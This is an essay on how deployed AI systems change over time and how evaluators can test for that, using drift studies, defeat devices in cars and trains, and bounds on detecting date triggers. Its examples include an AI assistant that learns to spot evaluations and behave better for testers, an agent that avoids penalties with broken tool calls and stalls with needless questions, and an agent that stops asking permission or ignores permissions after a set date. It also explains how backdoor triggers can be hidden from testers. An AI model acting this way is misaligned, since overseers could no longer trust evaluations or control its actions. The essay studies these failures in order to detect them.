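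In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure this kind of ageing. They defined a model's age as the time since it was last trained on then-current data. They tested four standard types of prediction model on 32 sets of records on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of records and tested it on records from a later date. They divided its squared error by the error it had made just after training.

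The models got worse with age in 91 percent of the 128 combinations. Some declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network performed well for a year and then began to fail, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Some errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could do worse at six months old than at twelve.

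A model with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so its error can grow only if the inputs, or their relation to the right answers, change. Vela and colleagues therefore went too far, for such models, in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. The different results for the neural network and the linear model show that some models are more sensitive to changes in the data than others.

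The measure of error may also overstate the decline. Eleven of the 32 sets of records were share prices, and they account for 44 of the 128 combinations. If a share price doubles and the model's error stays at the same percentage of the price, the squared error quadruples. Unless the team rescaled the prices, some of those models may appear to have degraded only because prices rose. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, warns against reading the 91 percent as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. The four model types also did not include language models.

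### Four hospital systems after release

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four prediction systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during that time. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a system gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Another was the calibration slope, which is 1 when the estimated risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme.

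| System | AUROC before release | AUROC, first six months | AUROC later | Slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Imaging-based risk | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

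In the first six months, the deterioration and sepsis systems still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates were already inaccurate. For the deterioration system, the later slope was 0.71 and the intercept was −0.36. If both numbers come from the same regression, an estimated risk of 80 percent meant a real risk of about 65 percent. A hospital that acts on every risk above a fixed threshold would then act on some of the wrong patients, even though the ranking still looks good.

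Kopanitsa found that calibration fell most when inputs were missing or arrived late, for example because laboratory results were still pending. Changes in patient demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with calibration. These are correlations from one organisation. Part of the first drop may come from the move to live data rather than time, so the further fall after month six is better evidence that calibration worsens with time.

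The systems may also have caused some of their own apparent decline. If a sepsis warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the sepsis never develops, the warning counts as an overestimate. The two systems that prompt staff to act lost the most calibration, which fits this explanation, but those two also had the largest increases in missing data.

Performance doesn't always decline over time. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (2026) reports stable grading of samples collected between 1998 and 2015. Agreement with the reference grades ranged from 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Because the samples came from an archive, the result shows that the model can handle past changes in samples, but doesn't show whether it can handle changes after its release.

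The training method also affects how fast a model declines. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a clinical model trained only on the most recent year of data lost 11.5 percent of its performance within two years at one health system, while a model trained to withstand drift lost 2.64 percent. A stable score is not necessarily a good one, since the method with the slowest decline over eight years started with the poorest worst-case performance.

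### The provider replaces the version

When a provider replaces a model, the old test results describe a model that some customers no longer use. In the best-known example, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford and Berkeley gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same tasks in mathematics, programming, medical exams and other areas. According to *Version Drift*, tairc's article on outdated evaluations, they found substantial differences and called for continuous monitoring. They could not tell how much of each difference came from changes to the weights, safety rules or other hidden parts of the service.

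"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its results support the claim that the name "GPT-4" referred to systems with different behaviour in those two months. People often cite the study as proof that GPT-4 got worse with time, but the results could occur without either version changing after its release.

Developers can replace a deployed model several times a day. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding agent Composer on interactions with real users and can produce a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours. The company described this method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. At that pace, an outside team that spent a week testing Composer could publish results for a model that Cursor had replaced more than thirty times since the tests began.

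The replacements seem to have helped on average. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's post, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These figures measure usefulness and speed, not whether Composer became more or less willing to help with a harmful request.

Updating a system to a new model version makes the model younger in the sense that Vela and colleagues use, but the rest of the system keeps its age. An assistant with two years of stored notes may get new weights, and the new model will read notes that the old one wrote. If the developer tests the new version only with an empty memory, the results will describe assistants for new customers better than those for long-standing customers.

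### Memory accumulates

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on accumulated memory, which studied ordinary use with no attacker planting false memories. In one example, an assistant has seen two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. It summarises the offers as a range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the assistant promises £20,000, which neither email mentions.

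A simple chart of violations over time can mislead. In one study, an email agent worked through 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, dated January 2000 to August 2001. Its cumulative count of violations, such as leaks of private information, rose over the period, but so did the count for an agent without memory. Enron was approaching collapse, and the emails were becoming more sensitive. A cumulative count would also have risen if the rate of violations had stayed constant.

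To separate the effect of memory from that of the changing emails, the team built up an office assistant's memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on. At each stage, they froze the memory and asked the same 40 test questions with and without it. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item.

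On two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, memory designs that search widely through old material reached memory-induced violation rates of roughly 30 to 50 percent, while a design that favours recent material stayed mostly between 10 and 20 percent. The rise in violations largely persisted when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

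An empty memory cannot induce a violation, so these rates must all start at zero, and some increase is guaranteed if memory ever does harm. The continued rise in the designs that search widely is more informative. The measure excludes cases where memory made an unsafe answer safe, so it doesn't show memory's net effect on safety. One of the two sets of questions contained only requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run. Random requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

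Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that run on a user's own computer and keep their memory in text files. They gave each agent 20 programming tasks and filled its memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as their memory grew longer. With GPT-5.4, exposure reached two of the 20 tasks on one platform and six on another. No agent flagged the problem.

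These experiments measure age by amount of text rather than number of days. By this measure, an assistant that nobody used for a year would not age unless software tidied its notes in the meantime. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that such tidying can change which information survives, whom the system attributes it to, and what the system may use it for.

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

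In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 15 days in simulated towns with shops, a police station and a town hall. The agents could vote on laws, and they died if they ran out of energy. Each of the five towns had ten agents and the same rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. The team ran each set-up several times and reported one representative run.

| Model behind the agents | Crimes over time | Agents alive after 15 days |
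|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Steady increase throughout | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Rapid increase until every agent had died, within four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Very few | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | Rapid increase, then almost level | 3 |

Akkil and colleagues present their study as evidence that short tests miss behaviour that emerges over time. The crime figures are weaker evidence of this than they first appear. They are cumulative, so the Gemini town's nearly straight line means its agents committed crimes at about the same rate throughout. A test of the first few days would have measured that rate. In the mixed town, the count may have levelled off because most of its agents had died, although the team also suggests the agents may have begun to restrain themselves.

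The deaths are better evidence for long tests. An agent can manage its energy badly for days before it dies, so a test of a few hours could have ended with all ten GPT-5-mini agents alive. But the consequences of a behaviour can take days to appear even if the behaviour itself doesn't change.

Other work on long-running agents provides less evidence. The 42 percent fall in task success in *Agent Drift* (2026) is a projection from a simulation, not a measurement of deployed agents. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a single agent that operated on 19 days over a 23-day period and kept detailed logs of its decisions. The paper calls its evidence limited and proposes comparing several such agents next.

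### An agent that reads its own start date

The agents in *Emergence World* can search a timestamped record of past events. An agent with such a record could estimate how long it has been running from the date of the first entry. This makes the agent hard to classify, because its memory accumulates like any other agent's, but if it behaves differently because it calculates that it has been running for 90 days, it is responding to its age.

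The agent's calculated age is *d* − *t*₀, where *d* is today's date as the agent sees it and *t*₀ is the first timestamp in its log. An evaluator could change one or both of these dates while keeping the rest of the log the same.

| The behaviour depends only on | Move *d* alone | Move *t*₀ alone | Move both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar date | Can change | Stays the same | Can change |
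| The calculated age | Can change | Can change | Stays the same |
| The amount of stored text | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

An agent that changes its behaviour 90 days after deployment looks date-dependent to a tester who changes only the current date. If two customers start using the agent in different months, a change on a calendar date reaches both on the same day, while a change a set time after deployment reaches them months apart.

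The calculated age can also be wrong. If the operator deletes log entries older than 30 days, the agent will never appear older than that. If somebody copies an old log to a new agent, the new agent will seem to have been running for months.

It can be reasonable for an agent's behaviour to change with time since deployment. For example, an owner may ask an agent to change a password every 90 days, and the agent can count the 90 days from the first timestamp in its log. But if an agent stopped asking for permission after three months because nothing had gone wrong, that would be a problem unless the owner's rules had changed. A test whose log goes back only a few hours would not reveal either behaviour.

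### The weights change during use

A fixed model becomes outdated as the world changes. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compared ways of keeping a model up to date, using Bosch data on 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods, which update a model with new data while trying to preserve what it learned before, reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 percent relative to the alternatives. These were narrow models for predicting maintenance, but developers of language models have a similar reason to update theirs.

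In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argued that continual learning would make evaluations expire. A safety institute receives a model, tests it and writes a report, which is useful because customers get the same model. If the weights change with every accepted or rejected suggestion, customers soon have a different model from the one in the report. The essay follows an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot through three scenarios:

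- *Capability drift.* CodeBot learns from security researchers' legitimate conversations and becomes better at exploiting software flaws, so the original test underestimates what it can do.
- *Refusal erosion.* Users object when CodeBot refuses a request, and many have a legitimate purpose. Because training rewards satisfied users, CodeBot gradually refuses less often.
- *Evaluation detection.* CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and is more cautious with them than with ordinary users.

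The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with memory, where an operator can delete a harmful document. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because deleting the two severance emails would not delete the misleading summary the assistant made from them.

Of the three scenarios, refusal erosion has the most support. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data is harmless. Those findings concern training that a developer carries out separately, but learning from users would change the same weights. The other two are plausible conjectures for which the essay offers no experiments.

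How long a test result stays valid depends on whether small changes to the model add up. Suppose a developer updates a model every five hours, which makes 864 updates in 180 days. If each update randomly raises or lowers the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points, the total change will typically be about 0.3 points. If every update lowers the rate by 0.01 points, it falls by 8.6 points. Refusal erosion would follow the second pattern, because users' complaints always push the rate down. A test with 1,000 harmful requests and a refusal rate of 95 percent has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the effect of a single update would not be noticeable.

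Evaluators can keep testing a system that changes after deployment, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that the model could learn from the tests and become better at passing them. A developer can prevent this by keeping its own tests out of the training data. Outside testers who use the ordinary product would have to rely on the developer to recognise and exclude their tests.

The essay acknowledges that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the most advanced models, and its author thought it was still far off by the standards of AI. Two months later, Cursor described a coding assistant similar to CodeBot, called Composer, which is also trained on people's reactions to its work. Cursor says it trains on real users because the person who oversees the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer.

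According to daily.dev, the training also taught Composer to produce broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. These behaviours are not among the Oxford scenarios, but they show that learning from live use can change a model in ways its developer did not intend.

Unlike CodeBot's weights, Composer's don't change in the middle of a conversation. The company collects interactions, trains a new checkpoint and releases it, so there is a fixed model to test at each step. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*, an unsigned news summary, says that the company runs evaluations on each checkpoint before release. If so, the old results go out of date within hours, but new ones replace them. A five-hour cycle still leaves little time for testing that takes human experts days.

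For general-purpose models, the admission from January 2026 still seems to be true. Anthropic has not withdrawn its promise of fixed weights, and no developer of a leading general-purpose model appears to have announced that it updates weights continuously from live use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) still treats continual learning in language models as a research goal. It also describes a risk beyond gradual drift: an attacker could feed chosen data to a model that absorbs new information quickly and steer it towards false or harmful beliefs.

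## Behaviour that switches at a set date or after a set time

Most changes that come with age build up gradually. But a system could also behave well for months and then change completely overnight, like the imaginary coding assistant that starts ignoring its permissions on 1 March 2027. Even frequent tests before the change would give no warning.

For one kind of request, let *u*(*d*) be the probability of an unacceptable answer when the model's input gives the date as *d*. The behaviour switches with the date if some condition C is true on some dates and false on others, and

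*u*(*d*) = *u*₁ when C is true, and *u*₀ when C is false,

with *u*₁ much larger than *u*₀. The condition C is a date trigger. It could cover a single day, every day from a certain date onwards, or a stranger pattern such as the last week of each November. If *d* stands for elapsed time instead, the same definition describes a switch after 22 minutes or 90 days of running.

| Pattern | From one day to the next | Over a year | Direction |
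|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensitivity to the date | A few answers in a hundred flip | About as many, or somewhat more | Both ways, so the average barely moves |
| Gradual drift | Almost nothing changes | The change can be large | Mostly one way |
| Switch | Nothing changes until one day, when most answers do | The change can be large | One way |

The direction of the changes helps to distinguish a switch from random sensitivity. Out of 100 requests, an ordinary change of date might improve three answers and worsen four, while a switch might make 90 acceptable answers unacceptable and improve none. A tester needs several dates to distinguish a switch from drift, because comparing only January with December shows the same fall in acceptable answers in both cases.

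### A timer in a diesel car

Engineers have built switches like this into ordinary products. After Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated in emissions tests, Germany's motor vehicle authority, the KBA, began testing other companies' cars. In May 2016, the newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that the KBA had found evidence that the exhaust treatment in some Fiat Chrysler Automobiles models switched itself off after 22 minutes. The official test normally took about 20 minutes, according to Fortune's *Now Germany Is Accusing FIAT of Running Dirty Diesels* (2016).

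A German court judgment on Gesetze Bayern (2023), Bavaria's database of laws and court decisions, also cites the KBA's findings, from a notice of 12 May 2016 about the diesel Fiat 500X. The KBA had found functions in the car that affected exhaust gas recirculation and the regeneration of a catalyst. Both systems reduce harmful nitrogen oxides. The catalyst stores these gases and fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, after which the engine has to burn extra fuel for a few seconds to clear it. A manufacturer can therefore save fuel by clearing the catalyst less often, but this makes the exhaust dirtier.

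A car has to run for more than 22 minutes to reveal such a timer, so the KBA must have run cars for longer than the standard test. Contag, Li and colleagues later analysed the 500X's firmware, the software stored in its engine computer, and identified a timer-based defeat device in *How They Did It*. They had bought the file from a website for people who modify their engines. They could not completely rule out that somebody had altered it, but the seller described it as original, and their main findings matched what the KBA had measured on real cars.

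FCA denied wrongdoing, and a spokesman said all its vehicles complied with emissions rules. Autocar's *Fiat accused of defeat device use on 500X* reported a further denial by Harald Wester, FCA's chief technical officer. Italian authorities also rejected the German claims, according to Fortune (2016). Germany then wrote to the European Commission about its tests of the Fiat 500X, Fiat Doblo and Jeep Renegade.

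Part of the dispute is about whether the device was legal, not whether it existed. The rules allow some reductions in exhaust treatment, for example to protect the engine from damage. When the Commission opened a procedure against Italy in May 2017, it was concerned that FCA had not justified the technical need for the device (ANSA, *EC opens FCA infringement procedure (3)*, 2017). In December 2021, the Commission stepped up the procedure and called on Italy to enforce penalties (Euronews, 2021). Private claims over other Fiat models continue. In April 2026, Germany's highest civil court sent a case about a Fiat Ducato motorhome back to a lower court for a new hearing (Bundesgerichtshof, 2026).

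Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into a monitor, which checks whether conditions rule out an official test, and a part that changes how the car runs once they do. The monitor can treat every drive as a possible test until something rules that out, so it doesn't have to recognise a test. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors ruled out a test in its Cadillacs when the air conditioning was on, because official tests at the time were run with it off. The Fiat's monitor could rule out a test from the elapsed time alone.

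A language model's behaviour could similarly switch on a date well after release, and no pre-deployment evaluation that gives the model the true date would trigger the switch. The remedy for Fiat's timer was to run the car for a few more minutes, but a manufacturer that knows the length of the new test could set a longer timer.

### A November date in Polish trains

The Polish case involves a calendar date. In spring 2022, SPS, an independent workshop, finished overhauling a regional train built by the Polish manufacturer Newag. The train's computer indicated that everything was ready, but the train would not move. A second train failed in the same way after its overhaul. The manufacturer's manual, about 20,000 pages long, did not explain the failure, so SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers.

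BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) describes how the researchers copied the memory of the trains' computers byte by byte, reconstructed the program from the machine code, and compared working trains with stranded ones. They found values that differed and changed them until a train started. They needed months more to find out why the trains had stopped. They analysed 29 trains and found that 24 of them had functions that the official instructions didn't mention.

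Several of these functions depended on time. In some trains, the software prevented the train from running once it had spent at least ten days at the coordinates of certain workshops. Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector, quoted by Railway Supply, also described a simpler rule under which a train that stood idle for more than ten days would not move. Both descriptions may be correct, since nearly every train had a different version of the software.

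Another train would not run on 21 November 2022. Its computer reported a compressor failure, but mechanics found nothing wrong with the compressor. The code forced this report if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021.

| Date | Day ≥ 21 | Month ≥ 11 | Year ≥ 2021 | Reports a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 25 January 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
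| 21 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 December 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The train had been due for servicing in November 2021, but it went in early and did not return to service until January 2022, when the condition was false. BadCyber concludes that the programmer probably meant "on or after 21 November 2021" but wrote the comparison incorrectly. As written, the condition is true on only 21 days a year, the last ten of November and the last eleven of December.

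A tester who mistakenly suspected a permanent switch might set the clock to June 2023, see the train run normally and conclude that there was no date condition. A tester choosing dates at random would need about 50 to have a 95 percent chance of including one of the 21 days. Testing every eleventh day would be certain to include a day in the December period, and would take 34 tests to cover a year.

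Newag denies the allegations and calls them slander by competitors. According to Rollingstock World, the company points out that maintenance brings in only about 5 percent of its revenue, that it had no physical access to the trains after delivering them, and that their control software works without an internet connection. The last two points are relevant only if somebody added the code after delivery. BadCyber reports that after news of the repairs broke, a software update removed a hidden way to unlock the trains from the driver's cab.

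The researchers do not seem to have added the conditions. *Newag admits* (rysiek, 2024) reports that Newag acknowledged during its copyright lawsuit that Dragon Sector had not modified the trains' software. But in March 2026, *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (Spider's Web, 2026) reported that Newag still denied programming its trains to punish visits to other workshops, and was suing SPS and the researchers, in Warsaw and Gdańsk, for a total of more than 11 million złoty.

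In both the Fiat and Newag cases, people became suspicious because of how the product behaved, then found the condition by reading the code. If Newag's trains had kept running, nobody would have known which of the thousands of conditions in their software to look for.

### What carries over to language models

Researchers have deliberately trained date triggers into language models, as Zahran and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. A model's weights can therefore hold a date trigger, but this work doesn't show that one would arise without anybody intending it. The Newag case is limited in the same way, because somebody wrote the code behind the November failures.

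The Llama models' reaction to some odd dates is the closest thing to an unplanned switch. With the date 17 January 3846, 37 of Llama 3.1 8B's answers flipped, 36 of them from right to wrong. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion trials. A date can therefore have a strong, one-sided effect that nobody planted.

However, this effect is a poor model of a dangerous trigger. It consisted mostly of open refusals, which a user would notice at once, and it occurred on dates that no user will see. Ordinary dates caused no such loss of accuracy, but an accuracy test gives little evidence about whether a model would, for example, leak passwords on one of them.

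A train's software can contain a line of code that compares the date with 21 November. In a language model, any such condition is spread over billions of parameters. Someone who can't interpret those parameters has to infer the condition from the model's answers, as the KBA did from the car's exhaust.

### How much a tester can learn from answers alone

In a February 2026 preprint, Srivastava works out how badly such an inference can fail in the worst case. The analysis covers all triggers, including dates. It divides inputs into those that trigger different behaviour and those that don't, and gives each answer a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible).

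| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *m* | Number of test inputs |
| ε | Share of test inputs that contain the trigger, at most |
| δ | Share of inputs in real use that contain the trigger, at least |
| *L* | Difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger |
| η | Accepted chance of missing the trigger |

If a share *p* of the inputs a system receives in deployment contain the trigger, its risk is *p*ℓ₁ + (1 − *p*)ℓ₀, where ℓ₁ is the average loss on inputs with the trigger and ℓ₀ is the average loss on inputs without it. The tester wants to estimate this risk before release.

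Srivastava first considers a passive tester, who draws *m* inputs at random from a fixed test distribution and sees only the answers. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers to every input without the trigger. The risks of the two models in use differ by at least δ*L*. With a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*m*, none of the test inputs contains the trigger, and the tester then has no evidence about which of the two models is in front of them. For at least one of the models, the expected error of any estimate is therefore at least

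(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

Suppose that one test input in 1,000 contains the trigger, but half of the inputs in use do, and that the trigger turns harmless answers into the worst possible ones. Then ε = 0.001, δ = 0.5 and *L* = 1. With 100 test inputs, the bound is

(0.5 × 1/4) × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.125 × 0.905 ≈ 0.11.

The safe model's risk is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5, so an unavoidable error of 0.11 is large.

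| Test inputs | Chance that none contains the trigger | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.046 |
| 2,996 | 5.0% | 0.006 |
| 4,606 | 1.0% | 0.001 |

The true limit is twice as high as the published one. After 100 harmless answers, the tester must give a single estimate, *r*. It is off by *r* if the model is safe and by 0.5 − *r* if it is unsafe. These errors add up to 0.5, so one of them must be at least 0.25. The probability that the test contains no trigger is 0.905, so the unavoidable error is 0.25 × 0.905, or about 0.23.

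Both figures describe the worse of two models and do not account for how common the unsafe one is. If only one model in 100 has such a trigger, a tester who sees 100 harmless answers and reports zero risk will be wrong by less than 0.005 on average. Srivastava also cautions that the bounds come from models constructed to be as hard as possible to test and do not imply that typical models behave this way. The result should therefore worry a developer more if a trigger was likely to begin with.

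The number of inputs needed to find the trigger follows from the same probability. If each random input has a chance ε of containing it, then

*m* = ln(1/η)/ε

inputs are enough to include it at least once with probability 1 − η. For ε = 0.001, this gives 2,996 inputs for a 95 percent chance and 4,606 for a 99 percent chance. Srivastava states the formula as a requirement, but the proof shows only that this many inputs suffice. The difference is negligible here, since the exact minimum for 95 percent is 2,995.

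The formula also assumes that the tester will notice the trigger's effect the first time an input contains it. If a model misbehaves on only half of the inputs that contain the trigger, the tester needs about twice as many inputs. Even then, the tester could miss harm that looks like an ordinary mistake.

### Testers who choose their questions

A tester doesn't have to draw inputs at random. An adaptive tester picks each question after seeing the answers to the previous ones, and may use inputs that appear in no standard test. To make this freedom useless, Srivastava imagines triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, so that every new question has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the tester has learned so far. The chance of hitting any trigger in *m* questions is then at most *m*ε, and the worst-case expected error is at least

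(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε).

With ε = 0.001, *L* = 1 and *m* = 100, this is 0.0002, about 500 times smaller than the passive bound. The hidden risk is small because scattered triggers are as rare in use as they are in tests. Once the tester has asked 1/ε questions, 1,000 in this case, the bound reaches zero and no longer limits what the tester can find out.

Srivastava uses a secret cryptographic key to hide a trigger from an adaptive tester, even when the trigger is common in use. Whoever runs the system holds the key and can easily produce trigger inputs with it, so every input in use can be one. A tester without the key would have to break the cryptography to find a trigger input, and no feasible number of questions would help. The result depends on standard but unproven assumptions about cryptography. It also fails if the tester can compute the function that the model uses to check for the trigger.

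The last result gives the tester access to the model's internals through a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the trigger condition holds. The probe's quality γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect probe scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores 0. To estimate the risk to within *e*, with a chance of failure of at most η, Srivastava states that it is enough to collect

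(18/(γ²*e*²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number from tests. For γ = 0.8 and *e* = η = 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each.

The proof of this bound corrects the measured losses for the probe's mistakes using a formula that doesn't work in general. If every answer has a loss of 1, the corrected loss should also be 1, but for a probe with a specificity of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.7, the formula gives 1.33. The separate formula for how often the trigger condition occurs in use is correct, so a probe could still supply that part of the estimate.

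Even with a corrected proof, the bound would be of little use for a future date, because it requires inputs from real use and there are none before release. A tester who had them and could score the answers wouldn't need the probe because, by the same kind of calculation, averaging about 740 scored answers would give an equally accurate estimate.

### Counting dates

An ordinary evaluation is passive with respect to the date, because every prompt has the date of the test. If the trigger is a date after release, ε is zero, so (1 − ε)^*m* equals 1 for any number of inputs *m*, and the passive bound never falls below δ*L*/4.

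Dates are unusually easy to test, because a tester can write any date into the prompt and there are few to try. The years 2024 to 2026 contain 1,096 days. Suppose a model misbehaves on every request on one unknown day in this period. If the tester picks dates at random, each test has a 1 in 1,096 chance of finding the day, and a 95 percent chance of finding it takes 1,096 × ln 20, or about 3,300 tests, because random draws repeat some dates and miss others. Testing each date once takes 1,096 tests and is certain to include the day.

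This agrees with the adaptive bound, which reaches zero at 1/ε questions, or 1,096 here. The search is also feasible, since Zahran and colleagues screened the same number of dates for each combination of model and benchmark. But one test per date is enough only if the misbehaviour is reliable and easy to recognise. If the model misbehaves half of the time on the trigger date, five tests per date raise the chance of catching it to 97 percent, for a total of 5,480 tests.

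A switch that stays on is much easier to find. One test with the date set to the last planned day of use is enough, if the model accepts the date as real. The tester can then find the first bad day by repeatedly halving the period. If the model behaves well under the middle date, the switch is in the later half; otherwise it is in the earlier half. For 1,096 dates, this takes at most eleven more tests.

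This shortcut relies on guessing the form of the condition, and the Newag trains show how that guess can be wrong. The programmer apparently intended a permanent switch, but the condition in the code stopped being true every January. A trained model's condition could be just as irregular, since nothing forces the model to learn a clean boundary. Testing every date in the calendar works for any pattern of dates, as long as the behaviour depends only on the date.

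To trigger a switch that depends on elapsed time, the tester needs a run that lasts, or appears to last, longer than the threshold. A 25-minute drive would have been long enough for the timer the KBA described. If an agent works out its age from a log, the tester can change the log's dates instead of doing a long run.

### When the date is only part of the trigger

The counting argument fails if the trigger combines a date with a rare request. Suppose a model misbehaves on only one unknown day in three years, and only for one request in 1,000. A random pair of date and request then has a 1 in 1,096,000 chance of triggering the misbehaviour, so about 3.3 million random tests are needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

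Testing every date in turn no longer reduces the number of requests much, because the tester still draws the requests for each date at random. Each of the 1,096 dates now needs about 3,000 requests, which again makes about 3.3 million in total.

| Trigger | Tests for at least 95% detection |
|---|---|
| Any request, from an unknown day onwards | 1, under the last date |
| Any request, on one unknown day | About 3,300 at random, or 1,096 in order |
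| One request in 1,000, from an unknown day onwards | About 3,000, under the last date |
| One request in 1,000, on one unknown day | About 3.3 million |
| An event that the tester cannot describe | No number is enough |

A tester who can guess which requests matter needs fewer tests. If the worry is that an assistant will delete files or send money without permission, the tester can request those actions under every date, which brings the number back to 1,096. Guessing won't work if the request has to contain a particular phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ sequences of ten words, which is too many to test.

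The harm a combined trigger does depends on how common the triggering request is in use. If it is as rare as in the tests, a service handling a million requests a day would give about 1,000 bad answers on the trigger day. But a request that is rare in a general test can be routine for a particular customer. A bank, for example, might send the same kind of payment instruction all day, so its δ would be close to 1.

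Claimants in a case before the Bundesgerichtshof (2025) alleged combined conditions in cars too. They said that exhaust cleaning could stop even before 22 minutes had passed if certain disturbances occurred repeatedly. If they were right, a tester who varied only the length of the drive could have found the 22-minute limit but missed the earlier switch-off.

Behaviour triggered by a future event is harder to test than behaviour triggered by a date. A tester can write "2 March 2029" without knowing anything about that day, but can't know what the news will be. If an election has two likely winners, the tester can prepare a news report for each. But the tester can't list in advance every possible war, scandal or new company.

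The same limit applies to the model, however, because fixed weights cannot contain the name of a person who becomes known only in 2029. Any trigger that depends on later news must be a more general condition, such as a mention of a president who took office after the training cutoff. A tester can satisfy such a condition with an invented president, so some event triggers can be tested before the event.

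For this to work, the tester has to think of the right condition and the model has to accept the story. A real change of president would be reported consistently in thousands of articles, on official websites and in users' messages. An invented one exists only in the tester's documents, and a model with a search tool can find that nobody else reports it. If the model responds only to well-confirmed news, it will look safe in every test before the event. After the event, the news could be in the background of every request, so δ could be 1 even though ε was zero in every test.

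## Tests before release that vary the date and the system's age

A tester can't predict the news, but can write later dates and longer histories in advance and see how the system responds.

### The paired date sweep

In a paired date sweep, the tester gives a model the same items under several dates and compares each answer with the answer to the same item under a baseline date. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

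1. *Choose items whose acceptable answers are the same on every date.* Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had GPT-OSS 120B check every question in their datasets, and it classed none as time-dependent. Zero out of 14,042 is a surprisingly clean result for MMLU, which covers law and world statistics, so a person should check a sample too.
2. *Fix everything else.* This includes the snapshot, prompt, decoding, hardware, batch size, software versions and grading code. When Zahran and colleagues upgraded one software library in a pilot, 10 of 32 responses changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's output, and the reported accuracy on GSM8K went from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.
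3. *Write down the dates before the first run.* Release day can serve as the baseline. The others should include the last planned day of use and several days in between.
4. *Run the baseline date twice, at the start and at the end.* With greedy decoding on the tester's own machine, the two runs should match exactly. If they don't, something other than the date is varying. On a hosted service, the churn between the two runs shows how much answers vary without a new date.
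5. *Make one change that has nothing to do with time.* A new batch size or a different session number in the prompt gives a level of churn to compare with the effect of the date.
6. *Count gains and losses for each date, with refusals and unfinished answers listed separately.* A refusal and a mistake in arithmetic both count as wrong answers, but they need different remedies.
7. *Test each date against the baseline, with a correction for the number of dates.*
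8. *Repeat the worst date on new items.* The worst of eight results is partly bad luck, so the loss will usually shrink.

### How many flips count as evidence

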